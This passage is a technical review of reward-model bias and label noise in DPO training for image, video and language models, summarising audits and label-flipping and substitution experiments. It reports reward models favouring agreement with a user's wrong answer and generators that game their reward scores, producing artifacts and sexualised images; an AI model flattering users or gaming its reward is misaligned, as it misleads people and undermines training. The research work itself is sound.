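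More informative prompts also reduce the bias. When the researchers replaced "a photo of a face" with a detailed description of each image, the correlation with attractiveness vanished for ImageReward and generally weakened for the other scorers. A labelling script can also correct the score directly. Mannering and colleagues fitted a linear adjustment for predicted attractiveness on 1,000 images per generator, which cut PickScore's correlations on the remaining images to between 0.03 and 0.11. This works only if someone has already found the bias and can measure it.

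### Race and gender in matched images

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined whether scores depend on the apparent race and gender of the person pictured. They used three collections of matched images, which show similar faces or scenes but vary the person's race and gender. For each scorer and prompt, they estimated how much of the score depended on race, gender and the combination of the two. They also ranked the groups within each matched set.

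HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. The order stayed the same for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so an association between White faces and praise cannot fully explain it. PickScore showed a smaller difference in the same direction. VQAScore ranked images of White people higher for positive prompts and lower for negative ones.

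Gender mattered most when the prompt named an occupation. Men's faces scored higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and women's faces scored higher for jobs that mostly women hold, with a substantial number of exceptions in which men's faces scored higher. Women's faces did not score higher for jobs that mostly men hold. The gaps were smaller in images that showed a uniform or a workplace, perhaps because these gave the scorer other evidence of the occupation.

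Some of the matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and Abdel Magid and colleagues concede that no true counterfactual exists for race. A score gap within one set could therefore have another cause. Patterns that recur across three collections are harder to attribute to such differences, unless the image generators made the same unintended changes each time.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers used ReNO to optimise images against each scorer, using innocuous prompts such as a person holding a book or riding a bike. Optimising for PickScore increased sexualised content the most. The share of images that an automatic filter classed as not safe for work (NSFW) rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

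The training data may be the cause. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier research that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, so the precautions Kirstain and colleagues took did not keep out all sexual content. That finding does not prove that users preferred sexualised images, and the audit did not test whether they did.

Optimising images for HPS or ImageReward scores often changed people's apparent race. Generators often draw a narrow range of people for a neutral prompt like "photo of a doctor", so the researchers first searched for starting noise that gave, for example, an Asian woman. They then optimised the image with the neutral prompt. Of the images that had first shown a non-White person, 89% ended up showing a White person with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with plain CLIP. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of women into men.

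When the researchers minimised the scores instead of maximising them, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White. The change seen under maximisation therefore depended on the direction of optimisation. If the noise found by the search were fragile, so that any change to it returned the generator to its usual output, minimising the scores should have had the same effect.

### Skin tone, one pixel at a time

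Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, used a much narrower edit that changed only the skin pixels, lightening or darkening them by up to 15 units of lightness. Xu applied the edit at six strengths to 210 real faces and 54 faces generated by Stable Diffusion XL, then scored every version with the neutral prompt "a photo".

On the real faces, PickScore fell with both lighter and darker skin. The average drop was 0.088 points, and the difference between lightening and darkening was too small to distinguish from zero. A preference for lighter skin would have raised the score as the skin got lighter and lowered it as the skin got darker. The Aesthetic Score also fell in both directions, with only a slight difference between them.

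Xu then made the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. PickScore's penalty was 1.22 times as large, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.62, so the skin itself did not seem to matter. Xu concludes that PickScore and the Aesthetic Score penalise departures from the original image, and calls this a fidelity preference.

The name fits PickScore only partly, since strong blur raised its score. On Xu's index, the reward for blur was 0.354, four times the skin-tone penalty. A bonus that large could reverse many close pairs in favour of the blurrier image. HPSv2 and ImageReward showed no general penalty for altered images.

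Many of the results from generated faces did not hold for real ones. When Xu used the Aesthetic Score to pick the best of four versions of a generated face, it clearly favoured darker skin, shifting skin tone by about one level on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale of skin types. On real faces this shift disappeared. HPSv2's choices moved towards darker skin on generated faces and lighter skin on real ones. PickScore's moved slightly towards darker skin on both, though less on real faces.

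### Where the two audits conflict

Xu and Abdel Magid and colleagues measure largely different things, although Xu's title suggests that their findings conflict. Abdel Magid and colleagues compare people who differ in apparent race or gender as well as in hair and facial features, while Xu changes only skin lightness. A scorer could ignore skin lightness and still favour White faces because of other features, so Xu writes that the results neither confirm nor refute the rankings by race. Xu also didn't test what happens when a scorer guides generation, so the pixel-level audit provides no evidence about the changes in race or the sexualised images.

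Abdel Magid and colleagues considered using skin tone as a stand-in for race but decided against it, because lighting and shading distort it in generated images. Xu's results support that decision. Xu found large skin-tone effects on generated faces but not on real ones, which shows how serious the distortion can be.

The two audits' standards of evidence do conflict. Xu argues that only edits within real photographs can separate demographic bias from differences in rendering, but the other audit's matched sets contain synthetic images. If a generator lights White and Black faces differently, part of the measured gap may come from the lighting. This is a reason to doubt the size of the gaps, but not a measurement that contradicts them.

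The objection matters less when the scorer is labelling DPO data, because the images in those pairs are generated. If a generator gives one group better light and PickScore gives better-lit images higher scores, the labels favour that group whatever the cause. Xu's results are then mainly a reason not to assume that the same bias will appear with another generator. The fidelity penalty matters even less here, since neither image in an ordinary preference pair is an altered copy of the other.

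A penalty for altering the image cannot explain the attractiveness results either. Edits that make a portrait more attractive and edits that make it less attractive both alter the original, so the penalty would lower the score in both cases and weaken any correlation between attractiveness and score.

### Rich detail and visible faults

At the ICCV conference in 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, reported that scorers mark down images that are richer than the prompt. Their explanation starts from CLIP, whose score they describe roughly as

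$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

where $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v)$ the information in the image, and $I(v;t)$ the information they share. Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. With 9 units in the image, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. With 16 units it drops to 4/8, or 0.50, although the image still shows everything the user asked for. CLIP doesn't actually calculate these quantities, so the formula is an analogy for what its training encourages.

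Ba and colleagues had a language model expand simple prompts into detailed ones, generated images from both with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and scored all the images against the simple prompts. The average CLIP Score was 0.340 for images from the simple prompts and 0.326 for images from the detailed ones. The average PickScore fell only from 22.034 to 22.012, which means a predicted win rate of 50.5% for the simple prompt's image, practically a tie.

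In another test, PickScore rated the richer image above the image that a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen in 75% of cases. Ba and colleagues count the other 25% as errors, on the assumption that the richer image is always better. No person judged those pairs, and someone who asks for a simple drawing of a cone may be right to reject the version with a crowd and a sunset. The richer images also came from stronger generators, which probably helped their scores. The evidence for a penalty on detail is therefore fairly good for CLIP but weak for PickScore.

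When Ba and colleagues fine-tuned the same generator to raise its PickScore, its accuracy in giving objects the right colour fell from 80% to 74% on the GenEval test. They also saw distorted styles and colours, even though the average Aesthetic Score went up.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained four versions of the image model Janus-Pro, each to maximise a different score: HPS, an object detector, a prompt-matching model, or HPS combined with the detector. Training with HPS led to oversaturated colours, while training with the detector or the prompt-matching model led to simple scenes centred on single objects. All four versions produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

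To test whether the scorers could detect such faults, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with visible artifacts and one without. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward reached 68%, counting ties as half. The Aesthetic Score reached 42%, so it slightly favoured the damaged images. The test did not include PickScore.

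When the images in a pair differ mainly in artifacts, HPS would therefore give nearly random DPO labels, while Aesthetic Score labels could teach the model to produce more artifacts.

### Language reward models

Text has an advantage for audits because many questions have a correct answer, so an auditor can show that a bias makes a scorer choose the wrong answer, not just that it changes the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five language reward models this way, four of them recent and among the best available.

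The length test used school mathematics problems. Each reward model compared a wrong answer with a right one of similar length, about 170 words, and then with a longer version of the right answer, about 480 words. The oldest model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the right answer when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and some preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Attempts to remove an image scorer's preference for attractive faces could overcorrect in the same way.

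Other biases appeared in all five models:

- An opening like "I'm not entirely sure" made them reject correct answers more often, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.
- The position of the correct answer in a list of options affected the score, with deviations of 2% to 28%. This is a separate matter from the order in which a model judge sees two responses, since a reward model rates each response on its own.
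- If the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred to agree in about 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right.
- Scores varied with how closely a text resembled the writing of a particular language model. The correlation was only about 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

A bias towards familiar styles can affect DPO whenever the two responses come from different models, because the label may then reward style rather than a better answer. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length, expressions of uncertainty and position by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. The same method failed for agreement with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right. They expect style bias to be hard to remove this way too.

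### From biased scores to DPO training

Most of these audits either measure only the scores or use the scorer to guide generation directly. Direct guidance probably magnifies the scorer's biases more than labelling a fixed set of pairs does, so the 19-point rise in NSFW images, for example, is not an estimate of how DPO with PickScore labels would change their frequency.

Shen and colleagues used DPO to train inpainting models on pairs that different scorers had labelled. GPT-4 then rated the resulting images for brightness, complexity of composition and vividness of colour. With BrushNet, the average colour rating was 81.3 for HPSv2 labels and 70.6 for PickScore labels, while composition ratings differed by 8 points and brightness ratings by nearly 6. With FLUX.1 Fill, all three differences were about 1 point or less.

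Shen and colleagues describe PickScore as favouring dim, simple and muted images, but they did not include the models before training in their comparison. It therefore cannot show whether PickScore labels made the images plainer or HPSv2 labels made them more vivid. Their check of the scorers' training data fits the second explanation better. In 1,000 pairs from HPDv2, which HPSv2 was trained on, the winners had clearly more complex compositions and more vivid colours than the losers. In 1,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, winners and losers were almost the same on both.

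The effect on quality depended on the generator. BrushNet already produces vivid images, and GPT-4 rated it 79.4 out of 100 overall before training, 79.9 after training on HPSv2 labels and 82.7 after training on PickScore labels. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer images and did slightly better with HPSv2 labels, at 84.7 against 84.2. When Shen and colleagues scaled up the HPSv2-labelled data, the other scorers' ratings kept improving while GPT-4's fell. Checking a DPO model with similar scorers can therefore hide harm from biased labels.

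## Label-flipping experiments: how much DPO loses when labels are wrong

To measure how wrong labels affect a trained model, researchers add errors deliberately. They pick a share of the preference pairs at random, swap the winner and the loser in each, and train with DPO on the result. They repeat this from the same starting model at other flip rates and compare the trained models. Only the labels differ between runs, so any consistent difference in quality must come from the flips.

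The loss from flipped labels is most informative as a share of DPO's gain, meaning the improvement from training on the original labels. If a model scores 60 before DPO, 70 after training on the original labels, and 65 after training with 20% of the labels flipped, the 5-point loss is half of DPO's gain.

In theory, flipping a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the average step early in training by $1-2\varepsilon$. If the gain from DPO shrinks in proportion, flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30% should reduce it by roughly 20%, 40% and 60%.

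### Image models

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the second version of Pick-a-Pic with two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The table gives the average ImageReward score of each model's pictures and the share of DPO's gain that flipping labels removed.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gain lost | SDXL | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
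| No DPO training | −0.15 | – | 0.51 | – |
| Original labels | 0.16 | 0% | 0.87 | 0% |
| 10% flipped | 0.05 | 35% | 0.79 | 22% |
| 20% flipped | 0.00 | 52% | 0.70 | 47% |
| 30% flipped | −0.05 | 68% | 0.66 | 58% |

Zhang and colleagues estimated the 52% themselves, and the other percentages are calculated from their scores in the same way. SDXL lost close to the 20%, 40% and 60% that the simple calculation predicts, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost somewhat more.

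For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the other three scorers (PickScore, HPS and the Aesthetic Score) gave results close to ImageReward's. Flipping 20% of the labels removed 46% to 47% of the gain on these scorers, and flipping 30% removed 67% to 71%. SDXL's results are less regular. With 10% of the labels flipped, its PickScore and Aesthetic Score were both 0.01 higher than with the original labels, so small differences between runs probably mean little.

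With 30% of labels flipped, DPO still improved Stable Diffusion 1.5, at least according to automatic scorers. Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as "a total deterioration of the model's performance" and point out that ImageReward turned negative, but the score was still higher than the −0.15 the model had before training.

### Video: flipped labels against missing labels

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between many unreliable labels and fewer good ones. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) tests both options on a video generator. Annotators compared pairs of five-second videos one second at a time, so each pair could have up to five labels. The researchers trained the generator on the labels for about 10,000 pairs, then repeated the training with 20% of the labels flipped, with 40% flipped, and with only half the labels but none flipped. VisionReward, a video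 scorer, produced the ratings in the table.

| Training labels | Fit to the prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| All labels | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| All labels, 20% flipped | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| Half the labels | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| All labels, 40% flipped | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.668 |

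On eight of the study's ten measures, DPO did better when trained on half the labels, with none flipped, than on the full set with 40% flipped. Both exceptions concern the amount of motion, which DPO had not increased in the first place. Wu and colleagues suggest that label quality may matter more than quantity.

With 20% of labels flipped, by contrast, their full set beat the intact half on nine of the ten measures and kept about 96% of the gain in visual quality. Discarding half the data to remove the label errors would therefore have been worthwhile here at a 40% error rate but not at 20%.

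The small loss at 20% is surprising, because in theory a flip rate of 0.2 calls for about 2.8 times as many pairs. The flipped set should therefore have been only as useful as a clean set 36% of its size. The segment labels may explain the difference. When the label on one second of video is flipped, the labels on the other seconds of the same pair are usually correct and directly offset it. Pick-a-Pic has one label per pair, so no other label on the same pair can offset a flipped one.

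### Summaries and chatbot answers with a known right label

Pick-a-Pic contained errors before anyone flipped its labels, and the video labels probably did too. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a large reward model to define the right answer. They fine-tuned a small T5 language model, with 770 million parameters, for two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. For each prompt they sampled eight responses and grouped them into four pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters picked the correct winner of each pair, and the researchers corrupted its choices in one of three ways:

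- Random noise flips every pair with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise makes a flip more likely when the two scores are close, as when people hesitate between similar responses.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before picking the higher one, to imitate an imperfect reward model.

The same large reward model then judged how often the DPO-trained model's responses beat those of the model before DPO. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, with a win rate above 50%, but slightly harmed the model when the labels were completely random. The paper's abstract mentions only the steep part of this decline, so readers may take a 30-point loss as typical.

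The image models lost a fifth to a third of their gain once 10% of the labels were flipped, whereas these language models lost most of theirs at the highest flip rates. Part of the difference may come from how the gains were measured. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so if a model trained on clean labels already wins most comparisons with its starting point, a moderately weaker model will win nearly as many. ImageReward has no such limit, so it shows the early losses in full.

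Gao and colleagues also tried raising $\beta$ to keep the model closer to the reference model. This generally did not reduce the harm from noise, and in some cases it made the results worse.

### A study in which flips hardly mattered

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) reported a very different result in *The Paradox of Preference*. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot, on GAIR, a dataset of 5,240 conversations with both human and GPT-4 Turbo labels. They tested the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10, and averaged four runs. Zephyr-7B scored 6.753 before DPO. Their appendix adds two larger datasets: UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, and SHP, from which they used 100,000 pairs based on Reddit users' preferences.

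| Flip rate | GAIR, human labels | GAIR, GPT-4 Turbo labels | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.722 | 6.994 | 7.225 | 6.441 |
| 5% | 6.759 | 6.956 | 6.872 | 6.453 |
| 25% | 6.731 | 7.013 | 6.691 | 6.272 |
| 50% | 6.703 | 7.081 | 6.403 | 6.244 |
| 75% | 6.584 | 6.984 | 5.928 | 5.664 |

On GAIR, the scores barely changed even when half the labels were flipped, which left the data with no information about which response was better. Devanathan and colleagues conclude that label quality had no clear effect on performance.

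A simpler explanation is that DPO had gained little from the labels before any were flipped. With the original human labels it scored 6.722, slightly below the untrained model. With the GPT-4 Turbo labels it gained 0.24 points, but it gained even more when half of those labels were flipped. The larger gain can't have come from the labels. It may be chance, or an effect of DPO training that doesn't depend on which response is labelled as better.

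The results on UltraFeedback support this explanation. DPO gained 0.47 points there, and flipping 5% of the labels removed three quarters of the gain. With 25% of the labels flipped (20% according to another of the paper's tables), the model was worse than before training. The drop at 5% is unlikely to be due to chance, since models trained on unflipped subsets with a quarter, half and three quarters of the data all scored above 7.3.

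GAIR itself provides an even better test, because Devanathan and colleagues later tuned $\beta$ for the human labels. The score on the original labels rose from 6.722 to 7.184, so DPO now had a gain of 0.43 points. With 5% of the labels flipped, the score was 7.078, a loss of about a quarter of that gain. The model and the labels were the same as before, but the results became sensitive to flips once DPO produced a gain.

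SHP only partly fits this pattern. DPO on the original labels made the chatbot worse, yet flipping 75% of them lowered the score by another 0.78 points, compared with 0.14 for the human labels in GAIR. Mostly reversed labels can evidently do damage even where the original labels didn't help. The difference between SHP and GAIR may be due to the size of the datasets. By the end of training on GAIR's unflipped human labels, the DPO loss had fallen from about 0.69 to 0.03, which means the model had nearly memorised them. A model can memorise five thousand labels without learning a rule that affects its answers to other questions.

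### Conservative DPO under flips

In *The Paradox of Preference*, conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate on GAIR, although it replaces hard labels with softer targets and so should in principle cope better with flips. With 75% of the GPT-4 Turbo labels flipped, it scored 5.456 against plain DPO's 6.984. With 5% of the human labels flipped, tuning $\beta$ almost closed the gap, to 7.063 against 7.078, so poor settings probably account for much of the difference at low flip rates. Devanathan and colleagues did not repeat the tuning at higher rates.

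A 2026 test confirms that conservative DPO can lose to plain DPO. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* reports experiments with Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's HH dialogues, with 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO trained on the same flipped labels. Conservative DPO won 11% to 19% of the comparisons, lost 22% to 39% and tied the rest. Robust DPO won 41% to 54% and lost less than 20%.

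The contrast fits the theory, in which conservative DPO weakens the learned preference further and robust DPO restores it.

### Flip tests from 2026

Three papers from 2026 also measure plain DPO more directly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compares DPO trained on flipped labels with DPO trained on the original ones, using 2,000 prompts and three random seeds. It reports a win rate, where 50% would mean that the flips did no harm. *TUR-DPO* gives win rates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Learning Where It Matters* tests Pythia-2.8B on HH and reports how often the trained model ranks test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

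| Test of plain DPO | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | 50.0 | 45.9 | – | 34.5 | – |
| *TUR-DPO* | 58.7 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 | – |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |

In all three, flipping 10% of the labels reduced performance slightly, and flipping 30% reduced it clearly more. These results suggest that DPO is sensitive to flipped labels, but they don't reproduce the steep fall at 5% on UltraFeedback.

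Flipped labels may do more harm when training runs for several rounds. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), repeated rounds of DPO on unflipped HH labels raised the win rate from 58.2% to 63.9%. With 30% of the labels flipped, plain DPO reached only 53.2%.

*PLC-DPO* contains the broadest set of stress tests, but they give limited evidence about plain DPO. Its main flip test compares methods trained on flipped UltraFeedback labels with DPO trained on the original labels, but does not include plain DPO trained on flipped labels. At a 30% flip rate, three methods designed to resist noise won only 31% to 39% of comparisons. The model without preference training won 5%, so these methods still kept much of the gain from preference training.

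That test used the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, which are too few to detect small differences. The researchers trained DPO on the original labels with three random seeds and compared the resulting models with one fixed DPO model. Their win rate on Vicuna averaged 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Changing the seed can therefore move the result almost as much as flipping a substantial share of the labels.

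Two other datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, provide indirect evidence. On the original labels, PLC-DPO and plain DPO performed about equally well. With 30% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO beat plain DPO trained on the same labels in 72.3% of comparisons on Nectar-60k and 69.5% on ORPO-mix-40k. The flips must have hurt plain DPO much more than PLC-DPO, though a head-to-head win rate doesn't measure how much either got worse.

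The tie test replaces up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally rated responses and marks one response in each as the winner at random. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30% of pairs replaced. Forcing a choice between equally good outputs therefore makes plain DPO do worse relative to a method that can recognise ties. Dropping the ties from Pick-a-Pic avoids this problem.

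### What random flips leave out

Except in the study by Gao and colleagues, the runs with "0% flips" used labels of unknown quality. If a share $e$ of the original labels is wrong and a researcher flips a share $f$ at random, some flips repair existing errors, and the total share of wrong labels becomes

$$e(1-f) + f(1-e)$$

If 10% of labels are already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels leaves 26% wrong. The average push towards the better output is proportional to $(1-2e)(1-2f)$, where $e$ is the share of labels already wrong and $f$ is the share flipped. Flipping a given share therefore shrinks the push by the same factor however many labels were already wrong, so a flip test can't measure the existing error rate or how much a developer would gain by removing those errors. Removing them all would strengthen the push by a quarter if 10% of the labels were wrong, and would double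 it if 25% were.

Some methods do better on flipped labels than plain DPO does on the original ones. Zhang and colleagues' Adaptive-DPO gives suspect pairs less weight. With 30% of the labels flipped, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Adaptive-DPO scored 0.31 on ImageReward, compared with 0.16 for plain DPO on the original labels. This may be because the original labels also contain many errors that the method gives less weight, or because it improves training for reasons unrelated to noise.

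Random flips imitate a careless annotator who clicks on the wrong picture regardless of what it shows. They don't represent a divided public well, because a random flip doesn't depend on who gave the label, while people with a minority taste disagree with the majority repeatedly and on particular kinds of picture. A flip can even make the majority's favourite the winner, as it would in the pair with the girl who used to be a cat. Zhang and colleagues warn that real minority labels depend on factors such as the difficulty of the choice, unlike their random flips.

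The mismatch is most serious for automatic labellers, whose errors depend on features of the output. Gao and colleagues found similar harm from three kinds of noise and concluded that the rate of errors matters rather than the type, but none of the three favours a feature such as length or an attractive face. Even the Gaussian noise, which simulates an imperfect reward model, gives each response an independent error.

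*Learning Where It Matters* also tests label flips that depend on the length of the responses. Flipping 10% of labels this way cut DPO's accuracy from 63.3% to 51.7%, close to guessing, while flipping 40% at random cut it to 57.0%. With length-dependent flips, accuracy then rose to 54.3% at flip rates of 20% and 30% and fell to 52.0% at 40%, so the exact figures deserve caution. Still, length-dependent flips did more harm than random ones at every rate tested.

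Xu and colleagues also made the chance of a flip depend on the pair, and found plain DPO among the methods most sensitive to this kind of noise. For images, Pham and colleagues compared random flips with labels that consistently favoured animated pictures over photorealistic ones. Their corrected version of DPO beat plain DPO by more with the animation-biased labels, and with labels from real models, than with random flips.

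## Substitution experiments: training on human labels or on machine labels

Developers choose who or what labels their data rather than setting a flip rate, and a substitution experiment tests that choice directly. Researchers label one set of preference pairs twice, once with people and once with a model, then train the same generator on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same. If the two labellers agree on 83% of the pairs, any consistent difference between the trained models must come from the 17% on which they disagree.

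The weak point of this design is the final evaluation, because a scorer that supplied the training labels, or learned from the people who did, may favour the model trained on those labels.

### Four ways to label 5,000 image pairs

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, built one pool of 5,000 pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic and another from HPDv2. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on each pool with four sets of labels:

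- 1,250 human labels, with the remaining pairs left out
- the same 1,250 human labels plus 3,750 labels from the model judge Qwen2.5-VL, treated as true
- the same mixture with a correction for Qwen's errors, which they call debiased DPO, or DeDPO
- 5,000 human labels

They then generated images for 1,632 test prompts. Each cell in the table gives the average PickScore, followed by the average HPSv3 score.

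| Training labels | SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without DPO | 21.64 / 4.81 | 22.01 / 5.24 | 21.48 / 4.65 | 21.60 / 5.11 |
| 1,250 human | 21.76 / 4.99 | 22.57 / 6.53 | 21.61 / 4.75 | 22.48 / 6.28 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen | 21.71 / 5.07 | 22.61 / 6.71 | 21.69 / 4.76 | 22.52 / 6.38 |
| Same mixture, corrected | 21.91 / 5.19 | 22.83 / 6.99 | 21.71 / 4.79 | 22.55 / 6.46 |
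| 5,000 human | 21.88 / 5.15 | 22.84 / 7.01 | 21.61 / 4.79 | 22.53 / 6.49 |

On the Pick-a-Pic pool, Qwen's uncorrected labels helped SDXL a little. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 3,750 extra pairs with these labels raised HPSv3 but slightly lowered PickScore. With corrected labels, both generators scored about as well as they did with 5,000 human labels. On the HPDv2 pool, the four results are much closer together. Qwen agreed with people on about 93% of those pairs, compared with 83% in the Pick-a-Pic pool, so there was less to correct.

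The correction did less well on a third measure, for which Pham and colleagues counted how often each of the five models had the highest ImageReward score for a prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic pool, the model trained on 5,000 human labels came first on 26.9% of prompts, the corrected mixture on 22.4% and the uncorrected mixture on 19.4%. The correction closed only 39% of the gap between the uncorrected mixture and the human labels.

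About 20 human raters also compared the models' pictures blind, with around 800 image pairs per comparison. Leaving out ties, they preferred pictures from the model trained on the corrected mixture to those from the uncorrected one 54.1% of the time, and pictures from the model trained on the 5,000 human labels to those from the corrected one 54.0% of the time. Both 95% intervals only just exclude 50%. The raters therefore placed the corrected mixture about midway between the uncorrected mixture and full human labelling. The paper's abstract describes the corrected method as matching full human labelling, which is roughly true only for the automatic scores.

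### Where Qwen and people disagreed

Pham and colleagues examined prompts on which Qwen and the human labels differed. They found that Qwen followed requests for an artistic style closely but seldom connected terms like "8k" with realistic texture. People favoured pictures that looked like photographs, and often overlooked a missing detail or the wrong style if the picture was realistic enough. One of the prompts was for a "beautiful painting" of an old coal miner, which a realistic photograph would not satisfy.

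Models trained on the uncorrected mixture reproduced Qwen's tendency and made more illustrated and stylised pictures, while those trained on the corrected version more often produced photorealistic ones. But the human label isn't necessarily better when the two disagree. If a user asks for a painting and then clicks on something that looks like a photograph, Qwen's choice fits the written prompt better. The correction still moves the model towards the user's choice, because it treats human labels as the truth.

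### How the correction works

As before, the human label $z$ is 1 if the second image won and 0 if the first did. Let $\hat g$ be the machine label on the same scale, which may be a probability, and $p$ the probability that the model in training gives to the second image winning. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\ell(p,z) = -z\log p - (1-z)\log(1-p)$$

DeDPO first computes the average loss over all $N$ pairs as if every machine label were true. On the $n$ pairs that also have a human label, it measures how far the loss under the human label differs from the loss under the machine label, and adds the average difference:

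$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac1N\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(p,\hat g) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(p,z)-\ell(p,\hat g)\big]$$

The loss is linear in the label, so the terms for a human-labelled pair combine into a single loss with a new target:

$$w = \hat g + \frac{N}{n}\,(z-\hat g)$$

Suppose a quarter of the pairs have human labels, so $N/n = 4$. If the machine gives the second image a 0.3 chance of being preferred and the person chose it, the target is 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.1. If the person chose the first image, the target is 0.3 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.9. Neither is a possible probability, but the targets average to the human rate across all pairs. For example, if people choose the second image in 90% of pairs like this one, the human-labelled pairs have an average target of 0.9 × 3.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7. The other three quarters keep the machine's 0.3, so the overall average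 is 0.25 × 2.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.9.

A target of 3.1 makes the first training step on that pair about five times as large as in plain DPO. The push toward a larger margin never falls to zero, so the margin of an isolated pair would grow without limit, as in robust DPO, and the method relies on similar pairs to limit it. In practice, Pham and colleagues filled each training batch with equal numbers of human-labelled and machine-labelled pairs. This lowers the multiplier from 4 to 2 and the target from 3.1 to 1.7, but the model sees each human-labelled pair three times as often as each machine-labelled one.

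Under two conditions, the corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over possible samples equals the loss with human labels on every pair. First, the human-labelled pairs must be a random sample of the pool. If people labelled only the hard pairs, the correction would overstate the machine's errors on the rest, unless the multiplier varied to compensate. Second, the machine's labels must not depend on the human labels used to correct them. A labeller trained on those 1,250 pairs could reproduce their labels perfectly and still make mistakes elsewhere, which the correction would not fix.

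The correction is unbiased, but it can still be inaccurate in a particular case. With 83% agreement, Qwen and people differ on only about 210 of the 1,250 human-labelled pairs, and the correction depends entirely on those. Pham and colleagues don't guarantee that it never does harm in a finite sample. It also can't remove a bias that people share, because human labels are its only standard.

### Better and worse machine labellers

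The researchers repeated the test on the Pick-a-Pic pool with other labellers. In self-training, the model being trained labels the 3,750 pairs using its current DPO margin. The table gives the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For comparison, the model scored 21.76 with the 1,250 human labels alone and 21.88 with all 5,000.

| Labeller of the 3,750 pairs | Agreement with people | Uncorrected | Corrected |
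|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 95% | 21.79 | 21.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 83% | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| CLIP | 50% | 21.46 | 21.90 |

The correction also helped with SmolVLM, a much smaller vision-language model. It helped least with self-training, where the labels do depend on the human data. The 95% agreement for self-training is from the end of training, and the labels were less reliable at the start.

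CLIP's labels match human preferences no better than chance, and, as one might expect, training on them uncorrected left the generator worse than fine-tuning without DPO. Such labels contain little usable information, so the corrected version should have scored close to the 21.76 from human labels alone, but it reached 21.90. Debiasing can hardly account for the extra 0.14 points. The correction may keep making large updates on human-labelled pairs after plain DPO's updates would have shrunk, moving the model further from the reference model in the same number of steps. Running plain DPO on the 1,250 human labels with larger steps would show whether that is enough to explain the gain.

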